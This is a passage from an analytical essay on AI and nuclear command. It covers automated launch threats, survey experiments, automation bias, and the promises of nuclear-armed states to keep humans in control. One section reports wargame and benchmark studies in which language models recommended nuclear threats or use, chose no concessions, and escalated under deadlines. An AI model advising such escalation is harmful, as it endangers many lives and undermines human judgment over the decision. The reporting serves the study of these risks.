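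Kahn intended all this as a warning. According to the Hudson Institute, the research organisation he later founded, he wanted a deterrent to be frightening, inexorable, persuasive, cheap, hard to set off by accident and controllable. The doomsday machine does well on the first four but badly on control, because if deterrence fails even once, the machine kills everyone and nobody can intervene. Kahn thought most leaders would rather accept a large risk of surprise attack, or give in to their enemies, than buy such a machine. He was relieved to find that nearly everyone he asked agreed.

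A real automated launch system would be closer to what Kahn called a "Homicide Pact Machine", in which a failure of deterrence automatically leads each country to destroy the other. He had similar objections to it, but he noted that officials minded it less because they preferred being killed by the enemy's weapons to being killed by their own. He also argued that neither superpower would build a doomsday machine, partly because both were fairly satisfied with the world as it was. That reason might not apply to a government that badly wants to change its borders.

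A doomsday machine can deter only those who know about it. In Stanley Kubrick's 1964 film *Dr. Strangelove*, which borrowed the idea from Kahn, the Soviet leader switches the machine on before telling the world about it. Daniel Ellsberg, a former colleague of Kahn's, recounts that a single bomb from an American plane under a rogue commander then sets it off. Schelling had argued more generally that if one side commits itself and the message does not get through, the other side carries on as before and both suffer the worst outcome.

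### A threat that leaves something to chance

Schelling also thought that a threat could work without being certain. In a crisis, forces go on alert, people are frightened and tired, and a false alarm or a misunderstanding could start a war that neither government wants. A country exposes its enemy to that risk just by prolonging the crisis. Schelling called this "the threat that leaves something to chance". It is easier to believe than an ordinary nuclear threat because nobody has to decide to carry it out.

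He worked out how large the risk would have to be. Suppose that the threatened country gains 1 if it defies the threat and gets away with it, gets 0 if it gives way and loses X if there is a war. If defiance leads to war with probability *p*, it should give way when

*(1 − p) − pX < 0*, which is the same as *p > 1 / (1 + X)*.

If war is 99 times as bad as successful defiance is good, a 1 percent risk is enough.

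The country making the threat has to allow for failure. Its enemy may misread the message, may already have committed itself or may simply care more than anyone thought. Let *f* be the probability that the enemy defies the threat anyway, and let the threatening country gain 1 if the enemy gives way, get 0 if the enemy defies it without a war, and lose Y in a war. On average, the threat is then worth

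*(1 − f) − f × p × Y*.

Suppose the chance of defiance, *f*, is 10 percent and the loss from war, *Y*, is 99. If defiance carries a 2 percent risk of war, the threat is worth about 0.7 to the country, compared with 0 for making no threat. If a machine is certain to fire, the risk, *p*, is 1 and the threat is worth −9. That threat is worth making only if the chance of defiance is below 1 percent.

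The theory therefore supports automation less than it first seems to. A machine makes the threat believable, but the threat is much bigger than the situation calls for, and any misjudgement by its owner leads to nuclear war. A leader who followed Schelling's reasoning would usually do better with a tense crisis and a small shared risk. Automation is most attractive to someone who is very sure that the other side will back down, or who no longer cares much about the consequences of being wrong.

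### What British MPs and voters made of it

Schwartz and Horowitz tested whether automation makes a nuclear threat work better. They asked British people to imagine that it is 2030, Vladimir Putin still leads Russia, the war in Ukraine ended in 2025, and Russia has just invaded Estonia. Estonia belongs to NATO, so Britain has promised to help defend it.

All participants first read an ambiguous threat, in which Putin warns NATO not to launch missiles or send strike aircraft against his forces in Estonia and says that Russia's warning systems could detect it. He does not mention nuclear weapons, though the text includes a reminder that he has them. Participants then read a second version, in which Putin says that Russia will immediately fire at least one nuclear weapon at Britain and other European countries if NATO does either. Some read that Putin kept the decision to launch, while others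 read that he had announced that an AI system would launch automatically when Russian sensors detected the missiles or aircraft. The second group also read that British and American intelligence had confirmed that the system was on.

They ran the experiment three times. They first tested 800 members of the public in September 2023, then about 1,060 people in February 2024. For the second sample, they cut a sentence saying that a computer and not Putin would make the final decision, because it might have exaggerated the difference. In October 2024 the polling company YouGov put the milder wording to 117 Members of Parliament. Because there were so few MPs, each read all three threats.

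An explicit nuclear threat affected the public much more than an ambiguous one. The share of the first sample who thought Russian nuclear use more likely than not was 35 percent after the ambiguous threat and 56 percent after the explicit one. Support for crossing Putin's line fell from 54 to 45 percent. Support also fell for military action that Putin had not forbidden.

Giving a machine control of the launch raised the first sample's average estimate of the chance of nuclear use by a further 12 percentage points or so, and the share strongly opposed to crossing the line rose from 10.9 to 20 percent. In their 2026 article, Schwartz and Horowitz report that the public was over 13 percentage points more likely to expect a launch under automation. But in the second sample, the effect on willingness to back down was not statistically significant.

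The MPs reacted differently:

| Threat the MPs read | Average estimate of the chance of nuclear use if NATO crosses the line | Opposition to crossing it (seven-point scale) | Average estimate of the chance of accidental use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | 34.3% | 2.5 | Not reported |
| Explicit, not automated | 38.5% | 2.8 | 26.3% |
| Explicit, automated | 39.1% | 3.0 | 28.2% |

MPs were about nine percentage points less likely to support crossing the line when the threat was automated than when it was explicit but not automated. Yet they did not find the automated threat significantly more believable. This doesn't fit well with the theory that automation deters by making people surer that the weapons will be launched. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs' best guess about whether the threat would be carried out stayed the same, but that they were less sure of it because nobody can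 reason with a computer, and so were more cautious. Another possibility is that backing down would be easier to explain to voters if the enemy had done something so extreme.

Explicit nuclear threats also had drawbacks for Russia. They made the British public more worried about Russia, more willing to raise military spending significantly and less willing to give up Britain's own nuclear weapons than the ambiguous threat did. Automation made none of these reactions significantly stronger, perhaps because the explicit threat had already made them about as strong as they could get. A leader who has already decided to threaten nuclear war openly would therefore do little further damage to foreign opinion by handing the threat to a machine. The public did think an accidental launch was much more likely under automation, by over 13 points in the first sample, while the MPs saw no significant difference.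 Fear of an accident might deter a leader from automating, but it might also make the other side give way.

These results have limits. Nine percent of 117 MPs is about ten people, few of whom would have any say in a real crisis. The MPs answered a questionnaire without advisers, allies or intelligence briefings. They were also told that the automated system was real and switched on, which is what a government would find hardest to establish. The experiment measured only what the threatening country might gain, not whether its leader would want to take the risk.

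Even at face value, the gains are small compared with what an automated threat would need. By the earlier figures, a threat that is certain to be carried out is worthwhile only if the chance of defiance is below 1 percent. In the first public sample, 45 percent of respondents still wanted to cross the line after an explicit nuclear threat. Opinion polls do not decide what governments do, but a leader who saw that result and automated the threat would be risking his country despite evidence that the chance of defiance could be far above 1 percent.

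People were also much braver than they should have been under Schelling's formula, given how likely they thought a nuclear strike was. They may not have thought one nuclear weapon would destroy everything. They may also have thought that giving way over Estonia would lead to another threat over Latvia, a possibility that a model of a single crisis leaves out.

### Claiming a machine that does not exist

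To use an automated threat, a state has to convince its enemy that the machine exists, but it can hardly let that enemy inspect the software. The enemy also knows that leaders dislike giving up power and that bluffing is safer than actually automating, so it might not believe an announcement.

Several factors can still make the claim more convincing. Schwartz and Horowitz note that recent progress in AI has made it technically plausible. A leader who says publicly that the system is on puts his reputation at stake. Spies and intercepted messages may confirm the claim or show that it is false. A state that is losing a war, or a dictator known to distrust his generals, would be easier to believe than a secure democracy.

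A bluff about having an automated launch system could work even if the enemy only partly believed it. If war would be 99 times as bad for the enemy as successful defiance would be good, a 5 percent chance that the system exists ought to be enough to make a cautious government hesitate.

A bluff is vulnerable to small tests, however. Schelling pointed out that a threatened country can often do what it wants in small steps, none of them large enough to trigger an all-or-nothing punishment. In the Estonian case, NATO might send troops and artillery first, then drones, and see what happened. An automated system needs a precise trigger, so the other side knows exactly what it can get away with. But if the system is real and its sensors mistake a drone for a strike aircraft, the test will start the war that NATO was trying to avoid by moving in small steps.

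### Which states might try

Schwartz and Horowitz expect most leaders to decide that automation is too dangerous. The two familiar exceptions are a country that fears decapitation and one that is losing a war. They add a third, a country that fears an enemy will use AI to win a conventional war so quickly that its own leaders are in danger within days. Countries have attempted nuclear blackmail before. In 1999, Pakistan sent troops into Indian-held Kashmir, apparently hoping its nuclear weapons would stop India from forcing them out.

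They worry most about Russia, which has a large arsenal, a record of nuclear threats and a history of semi-automated launch. It also has neighbours, some of them in NATO, that it might want to dominate. They report that American intelligence agencies at one point put the chance of Russian nuclear use as high as 50 percent if Russia's lines in southern Ukraine collapsed. Kahn's reassurance does not cover Russia, because its government is not satisfied with the present borders of Europe.

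Weapons that would survive an attack, the usual remedy for a frightened state, do not address this motive. A country with dozens of missile submarines might still want a machine to make its threats believable. Besides a formal ban, Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that governments announce in advance that they would impose sanctions on any state caught building such a system, and that NATO rehearse its response to an automated threat.

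In the earlier paper, Schwartz and Horowitz also suggest that a threatened country could declare publicly that it will not back down. Declaring this early enough might discourage a threat. But if the other side had already switched on its machine, both countries would then be committed to a conflict, as in Kahn's example of two incompatible criminal codes.

Timing may matter as much as the type of government. Any benefits of an automated threat would come within days, while the enemy's higher military spending would take years to produce new weapons. A leader who expects to be in office for another decade has to plan for those weapons, unlike one who expects to lose a war by the end of the month.

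## The case that machines will shape the decision even if a human gives the order

Some specialists expect a president to go on giving the launch order, while software increasingly determines what the president sees, which options are offered and how long there is to think. They doubt that the day a government lets a machine order a launch is the right thing to watch for, as both people who expect restraint and people who expect temptation do. In *Nuclear Weapons in the Age of AI, with Joshua Keating* (Anderson, Keating and Patja, 2026), a Lawfare podcast, Keating, a journalist, asked what a human in the loop is worth if that human gets all their information from AI.

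Kimball (2026) calls the human-in-the-loop principle "necessary" but "insufficient" in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*. He warns that commanders under pressure may receive "algorithm-generated menus of response options" that leave out more creative ways to end a crisis. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* cautions that if AI shortens the time for decisions so much that people need AI to keep up, it is unclear what human control would mean.

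### One alert, with software at every step

An alert in a quiet month, some years from now, might follow Blair's timetable for the United States. In this scenario, a satellite detects the heat of several missiles in minute one. Today the radars provide an independent check on the satellites, but in the scenario one program merges the satellite data with radar returns, intercepted messages and reports of submarine movements. The merged picture is easier to read, but a fault in the program can distort all of it. The officers on duty also cannot see the signals the program discarded as noise.

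By minute two, the screen shows 97 percent confidence. That looks more exact than the ratings that human teams give today, but it may measure only how closely the signals resemble a missile launch, which is not the chance that the country is under attack. That chance also depends on how likely an attack was beforehand. If the system never misses a real attack, then

*chance that the alert is real = a / (a + f)*,

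where *a* is the chance of an attack in a given period and *f* is the chance of a false alarm in the same period. Suppose the yearly chance of an attack is 0.04 percent and the system raises a false alarm once in fifty years, or 2 percent a year. An alert is then real about 2 percent of the time. Now suppose the same alert comes in a crisis, in a week when the chance of attack is 1 percent. The chance of a false alarm in any one week is only about 0.04 percent, so the alert is real about 96 percent of the time. The sensors and the software are the same in both cases, and only the politics differ.

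Agahi (2026) argues in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* that AI may be good at detecting launches but may not understand the political and military situation well enough to judge whether a launch is a real threat.

In minute four, the program ranks three responses, with estimated casualties for each and the number of American missiles that would be lost by waiting. The ranking depends on weights that planners and programmers chose in peacetime. If they penalized each lost missile and gave no value to a telephone call to Moscow, the program will rank waiting last. The president may still choose to wait, but that means overruling the program within minutes, when probably nobody on the conference call can explain the ranking.

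In this example, the software finishes the assessment several minutes early. The president could use those minutes to think, or the military could build the faster assessment into its procedures and expect an earlier decision. Blair's account of the pressure to launch early suggests that a military might favor the earlier decision.

When a leader has days or weeks to decide, AI's influence would be harder to notice. An analyst might use a language model to summarise intercepted messages, a colleague might put the summary into an assessment, and an adviser might quote the assessment to the president. Shanahan thinks language models used outside nuclear command may be a more immediate risk than AI inside it, because leaders might not know that AI had shaped what they read. He wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options.

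### Why people defer to machines

Automation bias, the tendency to defer to machines, suggests that many leaders would not be suspicious of the software's output. If they were, all this would matter much less. The bias misled the Patriot crews in 2003, and laboratory experiments have measured how strong it can be.

In a well-known experiment, *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students monitor gauges in a simulated cockpit. Some had a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to point out an event, these students responded correctly 59 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for students without an aid. When the aid recommended something that the gauges showed to be wrong, students followed it about 65 percent of the time, even though they had the gauges in front of them and knew the gauges were fully reliable.

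The participants were students with nothing at stake, so the percentages don't carry over to a president or a general. But a president would be under far more stress and would have no reliable gauge to check.

How much people defer to AI also depends on how much they know about it. For *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn had 9,000 adults in nine countries identify aircraft with advice from people or AI. Those who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. People with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, which levelled off among the best informed. Heads of government are more likely to know a little about AI than a lot.

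Better software will not necessarily solve the problem. Keating points out that people doubted the most advanced warning systems of their day in several Cold War false alarms, including the one that the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov declined to report as an attack. Today's systems are more accurate, so people may question them less. Suppose an old system is wrong in 1 percent of its assessments and its operators catch 90 percent of the errors. They then miss an error in 0.1 percent of assessments. If a new system is wrong in only 0.2 percent of its assessments, but its operators trust it more and catch only 40 percent of the errors, they miss an error in 0.12 percent of assessments, slightly more than before, even though the system makes one-fifth as many errors.

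### What militaries use now and what they plan

The imagined alert is more advanced than anything on the public record. In the United States, early-warning systems use semi-automated technology to detect and track possible launches, but according to Agahi they still rely on people to interpret the results. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons* reports that simpler forms of AI are already used in areas such as early-warning sensors, and that decision-support tools may follow. Scharre and Depp mention continuing work on AI for the cybersecurity of nuclear command. American laboratories also use AI to model how warheads age, but this has little to do with launch decisions.

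In his March 2025 testimony, the head of US Strategic Command also spoke of a chance to "bridge the gap toward adopting" AI in the nuclear systems architecture, which implies that a gap remained. In September 2026, Agahi reports, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit announced plans for software that would combine satellite, radar and other intelligence data and find connections that analysts might miss. If the military builds it, the first step of the imagined alert will largely exist. Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Czar Sees AI Role To Speed Up Decision-Making* reports that senior officers see a key role for AI in commanding Golden Dome, the planned American missile shield. In a nuclear attack, the shield would use many of the same warnings as the launch chain, though it is not part of that chain.

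American forces already use AI to analyse intelligence and identify targets in conventional war, as they did against Iran in 2026. During that war, a strike on a school in Minab killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children, by Agahi's count. AI's role in the strike is still disputed. Keating thinks it matters less than the outdated information that seems to have marked the school as a military target. Outdated information is a problem for nuclear decision support too, because faster software doesn't correct an old database entry and leaves people less time to notice it.

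For other countries, much of the evidence is speculative. Saalman (2026) surveyed official documents and technical, media and industry reports for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute in *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems*. Chinese institutions have reportedly worked on AI that predicts the course of hypersonic weapons, and a state missile company began work in 2015 on combining data from several radars. A Chinese military unit reportedly bought an AI platform in 2020 to warn of cyberattacks. But Saalman writes only that China's nuclear-capable bombers "may" have AI decision aids, and she found few official details of how Chinese nuclear command works. In India, she found signs of AI in the manufacture of nuclear-capable missiles, but Indian envoys to the United Nations refused to discuss AI and nuclear weapons with her. The survey does not cover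 the other six nuclear-armed states.

Shanahan saw no sign in September 2025 that states meant to put AI directly into nuclear command, but called indirect integration through neighbouring systems "all but certain". The Defense Innovation Unit's announcement a year later suggests that direct and indirect integration are already hard to tell apart.

### Language models in nuclear crises

Language models may end up advising on nuclear matters. Two studies from 2026 used very different methods to test what the models tend to recommend.

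In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two invented nuclear powers, loosely based on the Cold War superpowers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. They had 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war, and chose without seeing the opponent's current move. Nuclear moves had a 5 to 15 percent chance of accidentally becoming more severe, and the opponent could not tell that this was an accident.

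Payne reports that tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield, were used in 95 percent of the games, and that a strategic strike on the enemy's homeland was threatened in 76 percent. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice when accidents escalated its lesser attacks or threats. No model picked any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing.

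The figure for tactical use should probably be discounted somewhat. Payne counts every choice at or above that level of the escalation ladder, and the higher levels include threats of a strategic strike, so the total may include games in which nobody used a nuclear weapon. The rules also rewarded aggression. The player who took the more severe action generally gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game, so a model that escalated may have been playing well.

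The effect of deadlines is more worrying for anyone planning to use such a model in a real alert. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 reached the tactical level 17 percent of the time and lost every game against the other models. In games with a deadline, it reached that level every time and won 75 percent. The games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so Payne cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario. Still, a model that seemed cautious without a deadline became aggressive when time was short, as it would be during a missile attack.

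*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) used separate questions instead of a game to get a much larger sample. Two specialists in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, 76 about escalation and the rest about arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. Varying the country and the wording produced 9,514 questions. Eight models answered each question five times, with the options in random order, for about 380,000 answers in all.

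In the escalation scenarios, a model could advise no escalation, a threat or use of conventional force, or a threat or use of nuclear force. The share of answers that chose a nuclear option ranged from 8 percent for ERNIE to 23 percent for GLM, and nearly all of these were threats. Each model recommended using a nuclear weapon in less than 2 percent of its answers, and Claude never did.

The models were also inconsistent. All five answers to an escalation question matched only 43 percent of the time, and for 24 percent of questions the same model gave both nuclear and non-nuclear answers:

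| Model | Escalation questions with five identical answers | Escalation questions with both nuclear and non-nuclear answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 72% | 13% |
| ERNIE 4.5 | 49% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 17% |
| GPT-5.2 | 47% | 21% |
| Qwen3 | 37% | 27% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 36% | 20% |
| GLM-4.7 | 31% | 34% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25% | 42% |

An adviser who asked DeepSeek for a recommendation would often get a different one if they asked again. Jensen and colleagues ran the models on a setting that allows some randomness. A military could choose a setting that gives more repeatable answers, but that would hide the uncertainty from the user without improving the advice. Consistency also doesn't guarantee restraint, since Gemini was the most consistent model and recommended nuclear use most often.

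On average, the models chose a nuclear option 31 percent of the time when advising North Korea and about 10 percent when advising the United States. Some of this gap may reflect real differences in policy. Adding sentences about a threat to the country's survival and a possible strategic nuclear strike raised the rate by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek and about 4 points for GPT and GLM, with no significant increase for the others.

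One study found nuclear use in nearly every game, and the other found it in under 2 percent of answers. Repetition explains part of the gap. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, with two players choosing each turn. If every choice carried a 2 percent chance of nuclear use, almost half of the games would include it. The scoring, the opponents' provocations and the way Payne counted could account for much of the rest.

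OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have released stronger models since these tests, and those may behave differently. A military system would also have its own instructions, data and safeguards. Jensen and colleagues had no human answers to compare with the models', and their multiple-choice format didn't let the models ask for more information or send the other side a private message. Most importantly, the claim that machines will shape nuclear decisions depends on how far leaders would follow a model's advice, and neither study could measure this because no human received the advice.

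### Advice that slows a decision down

Supporters of decision support reply that bad information has always been a danger and that software could reduce it. Agahi describes several ways. In 2024 the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing software for the US Space Force to identify missiles by their speed, shape and altitude, which should reduce false tracks. Other programs could compare the heat of a suspected launch with records of known missiles, or spot odd readings that point to a broken sensor. The Federation of American Scientists notes that faster processing of warning data could give leaders more time. Some Chinese scholars in Saalman's survey also think better early warning would make misjudgements less likely.

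Scharre has proposed an AI system built to argue that an alarm is false. When a warning came in, it would look for every innocent explanation, such as a satellite launch, a failed component or a test tape left running, and present the best one to the people deciding how to respond.

An automated adviser that questions attack warnings is a clever answer to automation bias, because a person who sees two systems disagree has to think about why instead of simply accepting one recommendation. For a state with secure submarines, the adviser's mistakes would also do limited harm. If it wrongly cast doubt on a real attack, the president might lose some land-based missiles by waiting, but could still retaliate. If it exposed a false alarm, it might prevent a nuclear war. A state that expects to lose most of its weapons in the first strike would find this trade-off much less attractive.

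A program that argued that every alarm was false would need careful design, because officers would soon learn to ignore it. They would have to judge it by the strength of its argument and treat a weak argument as a sign that the attack might be real. The program would also need some data that did not come through the main warning software, or it might repeat that software's errors. An enemy planning a surprise attack would have a strong motive to tamper with it.

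The disagreement is therefore more about what governments use AI for in nuclear command than about whether it belongs there. Software that checks sensors or looks for innocent explanations tends to make a launch less likely, while software that ranks responses or shortens the briefing may make one more likely. The American plans made public so far include both kinds. Generals who want a quicker decision could also buy the same product as generals who want a better-informed one.

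### A promise kept in words

Self-interest is a much weaker safeguard against machines shaping the decision than against automated launch, because each piece of decision support looks like an improvement when a military buys it, and some are real improvements. Even in a country that sincerely opposes automated launch, the president's role could shrink over twenty years of sensible-looking upgrades without any official deciding to reduce it.

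A state could do all of this and still keep a promise of human control, because most such promises cover the decision to use nuclear weapons and not the information behind it. American law has a similar gap. A policy statement that Congress passed for 2025 requires "positive human actions" in carrying out the president's decisions about nuclear weapons. A president who accepted the first option on a screen after twenty seconds would satisfy that requirement. That president would formally be in the loop, but the Federation of American Scientists warns that excessive deference can turn a person who makes the decision into one who merely watches the machine make it.

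Other countries could hardly detect the change, since the procedure and the chain of command would look the same. Even the government concerned might not notice. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues that human launch authority will mean little unless states turn the principle into working safeguards. Kimball suggests automated "firebreaks" that would block AI-enabled actions leading towards nuclear escalation, along with regular reports and independent audits. The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants every nuclear-armed state to carry out periodic independent reviews of its nuclear systems and to consider AI in those reviews.

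A state could do much on its own to test whether its officers would reject bad advice from software. The Federation of American Scientists recommends testing AI tools with operators who are tired, distracted or under pressure. A military could also feed false warnings into its exercises, have the software endorse them with high confidence, and count how many officers refuse its recommendation. If hardly any did, leaving the decision to a human would provide little protection, whatever the government had promised.

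## The case for binding rules, and what nuclear-armed states have promised instead

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have promised, in varying terms, to keep people in control of their nuclear weapons. Supporters of binding rules think these promises are too weak to rely on. A government can drop its promise overnight, the states have not agreed on what the promises mean, and nobody outside a country can check whether it is keeping them.

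American votes at the United Nations show how quickly a position can change. In 2024 the United States voted for a General Assembly resolution on military AI. In 2025, under a new president, it voted against a similar one because it feared a "global governance regime" for the technology, as Klare reported in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (2025). The American promise on nuclear launch, which the Biden administration made in 2022, has survived the change of president, and the Trump administration repeated it in May 2026. But a president could withdraw it without a vote in Congress or abandon it in secret.

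Treaties are harder to leave, though governments do leave them. In 2025 Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland began to withdraw from the treaty that bans anti-personnel landmines. Bjertén and Varella (2025) note in *A New World Order Requires Bold Action* that Ukraine also decided to "suspend" its obligations, which the treaty does not permit. A state that withdraws must give six months' notice, so other countries have some warning. The same notice period would be useful in a treaty against automating nuclear launch, because the leaders most tempted to automate are in a crisis or losing a war and cannot wait six months. They might break the treaty instead.

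The promises are also vague. The Arms Control Association finds no agreed definitions or limits for AI in nuclear operations, and in July 2026 it knew of no active talks between the major nuclear powers on how to put human control into practice. Russia treats the vagueness as a reason not to write such promises into international agreements, and in December 2024 it objected to terms such as "meaningful human control" because international law does not clearly define them. Supporters of a treaty would answer that negotiators could define the terms in the treaty itself.

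Schwartz and Horowitz, who tested automated threats on British MPs and voters, want a binding ban that each country would write into its own law, even though other countries may never be able to verify compliance. A domestic law can do some good without foreign inspectors, because officials with security clearances can enforce it. An auditor could look for an illegal system, a government lawyer could stop a contract for one, and an officer could refuse to switch it on. A president who wanted the system would have to ask the legislature to repeal the law or order many people to break it, and either would be hard to keep secret.

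A domestic ban depends on courts, legislatures and auditors with some independence, so it would work best in the countries least likely to automate. Schwartz and Horowitz worry most about Russia, where the president could probably change such a law at will.

Congress's defence law for fiscal year 2025 states a policy that AI "should not compromise" the principle of human action, which is weaker than a prohibition. A ban would also need a precise rule. The rule could be that no system may send a valid launch order unless an authorised person has decided to launch after learning of the attack. This would exclude a machine that acts on choices a president made in peacetime. It would still allow Britain's sealed letters if a submarine commander has to decide whether to fire after reading one. It would not restrict software that shapes what the person believes.

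### What the nine states have said

Many of the declarations come from papers that governments submitted to conferences of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), whose members meet every few years to review it. The Arms Control Association collected the wordings in this table. Two of the Russian and Chinese texts are broad enough that their scope is open to interpretation.

| State | Date and document | What it promised | Does it cover the information behind the decision? |
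|---|---|---|---|
| United States, United Kingdom and France | August 2022, joint paper for the NPT conference | Human control and involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use | Yes |
| United States | Fiscal year 2025, defence law | AI should not compromise "positive human actions" in carrying out the president's nuclear decisions | No |
| United States | May 2026, report for the NPT conference | A human in the loop "in all cases" for informing and executing the president's decisions to start or end nuclear use | Yes |
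| United Kingdom | June 2022, defence AI strategy | "Human political control" of its nuclear weapons at all times, whatever use it makes of AI | No |
| Russia | 2026, report for the NPT conference | Human involvement and judgment play "a decisive role", with strict oversight by the top leadership | Unclear |
| China, with the United States | November 2024, statement by Xi Jinping and Joe Biden | Human control over "the decision to use nuclear weapons" | No |
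| China | November 2025, arms control white paper | People take "the ultimate responsibility" and control all relevant weapons systems | Unclear |
| India | February 2026, foreign secretary's speech in Geneva | Decisions on nuclear weapons "will remain under human control" | No |
| Pakistan | Submission to the UN, after December 2024 | Supports "meaningful human control" over decisions to use nuclear weapons | No, but a 2024 text it endorsed does |
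| Israel | None listed | None listed | Not applicable |
| North Korea | None listed | None listed | Not applicable |

The joint American, British and French text of 2022 goes furthest, because it covers human involvement in the actions that inform a decision as well as those that carry it out. It would therefore apply to a program that merged the warning data and ranked the president's options. The same wording appears in the Blueprint for Action, from a 2024 conference in South Korea on responsible military AI. The three Western powers and Pakistan endorsed the Blueprint, so Pakistan has accepted a wider commitment on paper than India has. But the wording doesn't specify how much involvement is enough, so an analyst who glances at a machine's summary before passing it on would count as involved.

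The dead hand that Lowther and McGiffin proposed in 2024 is a good test of these wordings. They argue that a president who chose the responses in peacetime has already decided. A government that accepted this argument could build the system and still claim to have kept the promise Xi and Biden made, or India's. It would have more trouble with the 2022 text or the American law, which both require people to take part in carrying out the decision. A missile crew that turned its keys on the system's order might satisfy even that requirement.

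Small changes in the wording of these promises may also matter. In October 2022 the Biden administration promised a human in the loop "for all actions critical to" informing and executing a president's decision. The Trump administration's May 2026 version uses the phrase "in all cases" but no longer mentions all critical actions. The older wording, read strictly, puts a person at every critical step, while the newer wording might require only one person somewhere in the process. The drafters may not have intended any difference, and nobody can be sure without agreed definitions.

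Russia's statement is more a description of how it runs its forces today than a promise. The statement would be consistent with a system like Perimetr, in which duty officers still make part of the decision.

The Arms Control Association lists no commitment from Israel or North Korea to keep humans in control of nuclear launches. Israel does not officially acknowledge that it has nuclear weapons, so it would have difficulty publishing a rule for launching them. North Korea does acknowledge its weapons, but its law on automatic retaliation appears to conflict with such a commitment.

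### The understandings between Washington and Beijing

China was slow to promise human control over the use of nuclear weapons. In January 2021 an American government commission on AI recommended that the leading states affirm that only people can authorise their use. The three Western powers made their joint commitment in August 2022. In May 2024 a State Department official publicly asked China and Russia to match it. That September China attended the conference in South Korea but did not endorse the blueprint. Chinese diplomats had long preferred to discuss a mutual promise not to use nuclear weapons first, which the United States has refused to make.

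Xi and Biden then met on 16 November 2024 and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Their one-sentence statement defined no terms and set out no procedure, but it specifically addressed nuclear weapons and the decision to use them. A year later, the UN General Assembly took note of the statement and urged other states to make similar declarations.

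The next large step came under Donald Trump, when Xi made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September 2026. *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026) describes the Chinese account of the talks, in which Xi called for AI to stay under human control and proposed that the two countries jointly prevent its misuse. The practical results were modest. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists a regular dialogue on AI, a channel for AI incidents and a plan for the two militaries to sign a memorandum on crisis communication. The list does not include human control of nuclear weapons and mentions such weapons only in connection with Iran.

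The White House said both leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", or SI, but the Chinese list refers to AI throughout. Berkowitz noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that it was also unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel or what each side would tell the other. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance", according to Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026). Analysts quoted by CBS News in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) still thought the new working groups could help stop disputes from escalating.

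Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that they had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He added that SI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". Bessent cites no document and does not mention nuclear weapons in the Reuters report, which AsiaOne published as *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

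Neither government appears to have published a joint text, if one exists. Nine days after the meeting, Udinmwen reported in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that neither side had explained how the understanding would work. Trump described the understanding differently from Bessent. He said at a White House press conference that he and Xi had agreed to develop AI safety rules together, according to *特朗普表示与习近平主席就制定人工智能领域的共同安全措施达成一致* (2026), by the Russian state news agency Sputnik. But at the talks, Trump had warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi had again called for human control, Euronews reported in *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

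As Bessent described it, the Shenzhen understanding is wider but weaker than the 2024 statement. It is wider because it covers conventional war, where the United States has resisted limits. A nuclear strike would surely count as a major military action, so it should be covered too. The understanding is weaker because a person can be "involved" in a decision without controlling it, and an officer who could only cancel a machine's countdown might count as involved. Bessent was speaking in a television interview, so it would be unwise to read much into his exact wording, but until one of the governments publishes a text, his account is the best evidence of what the two presidents agreed.

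### A resolution that no nuclear-armed state supported

In 2025 Mexico asked the UN General Assembly to address AI in nuclear command for the first time. The Assembly's resulting resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), demands that states maintain "human control and oversight" over their nuclear command systems until they have eliminated nuclear weapons. It urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies ensuring that these systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons". It also asks them to tell other countries, voluntarily and without endangering their own security, how they carry out those policies. The resolution is not binding, despite the word "demands".

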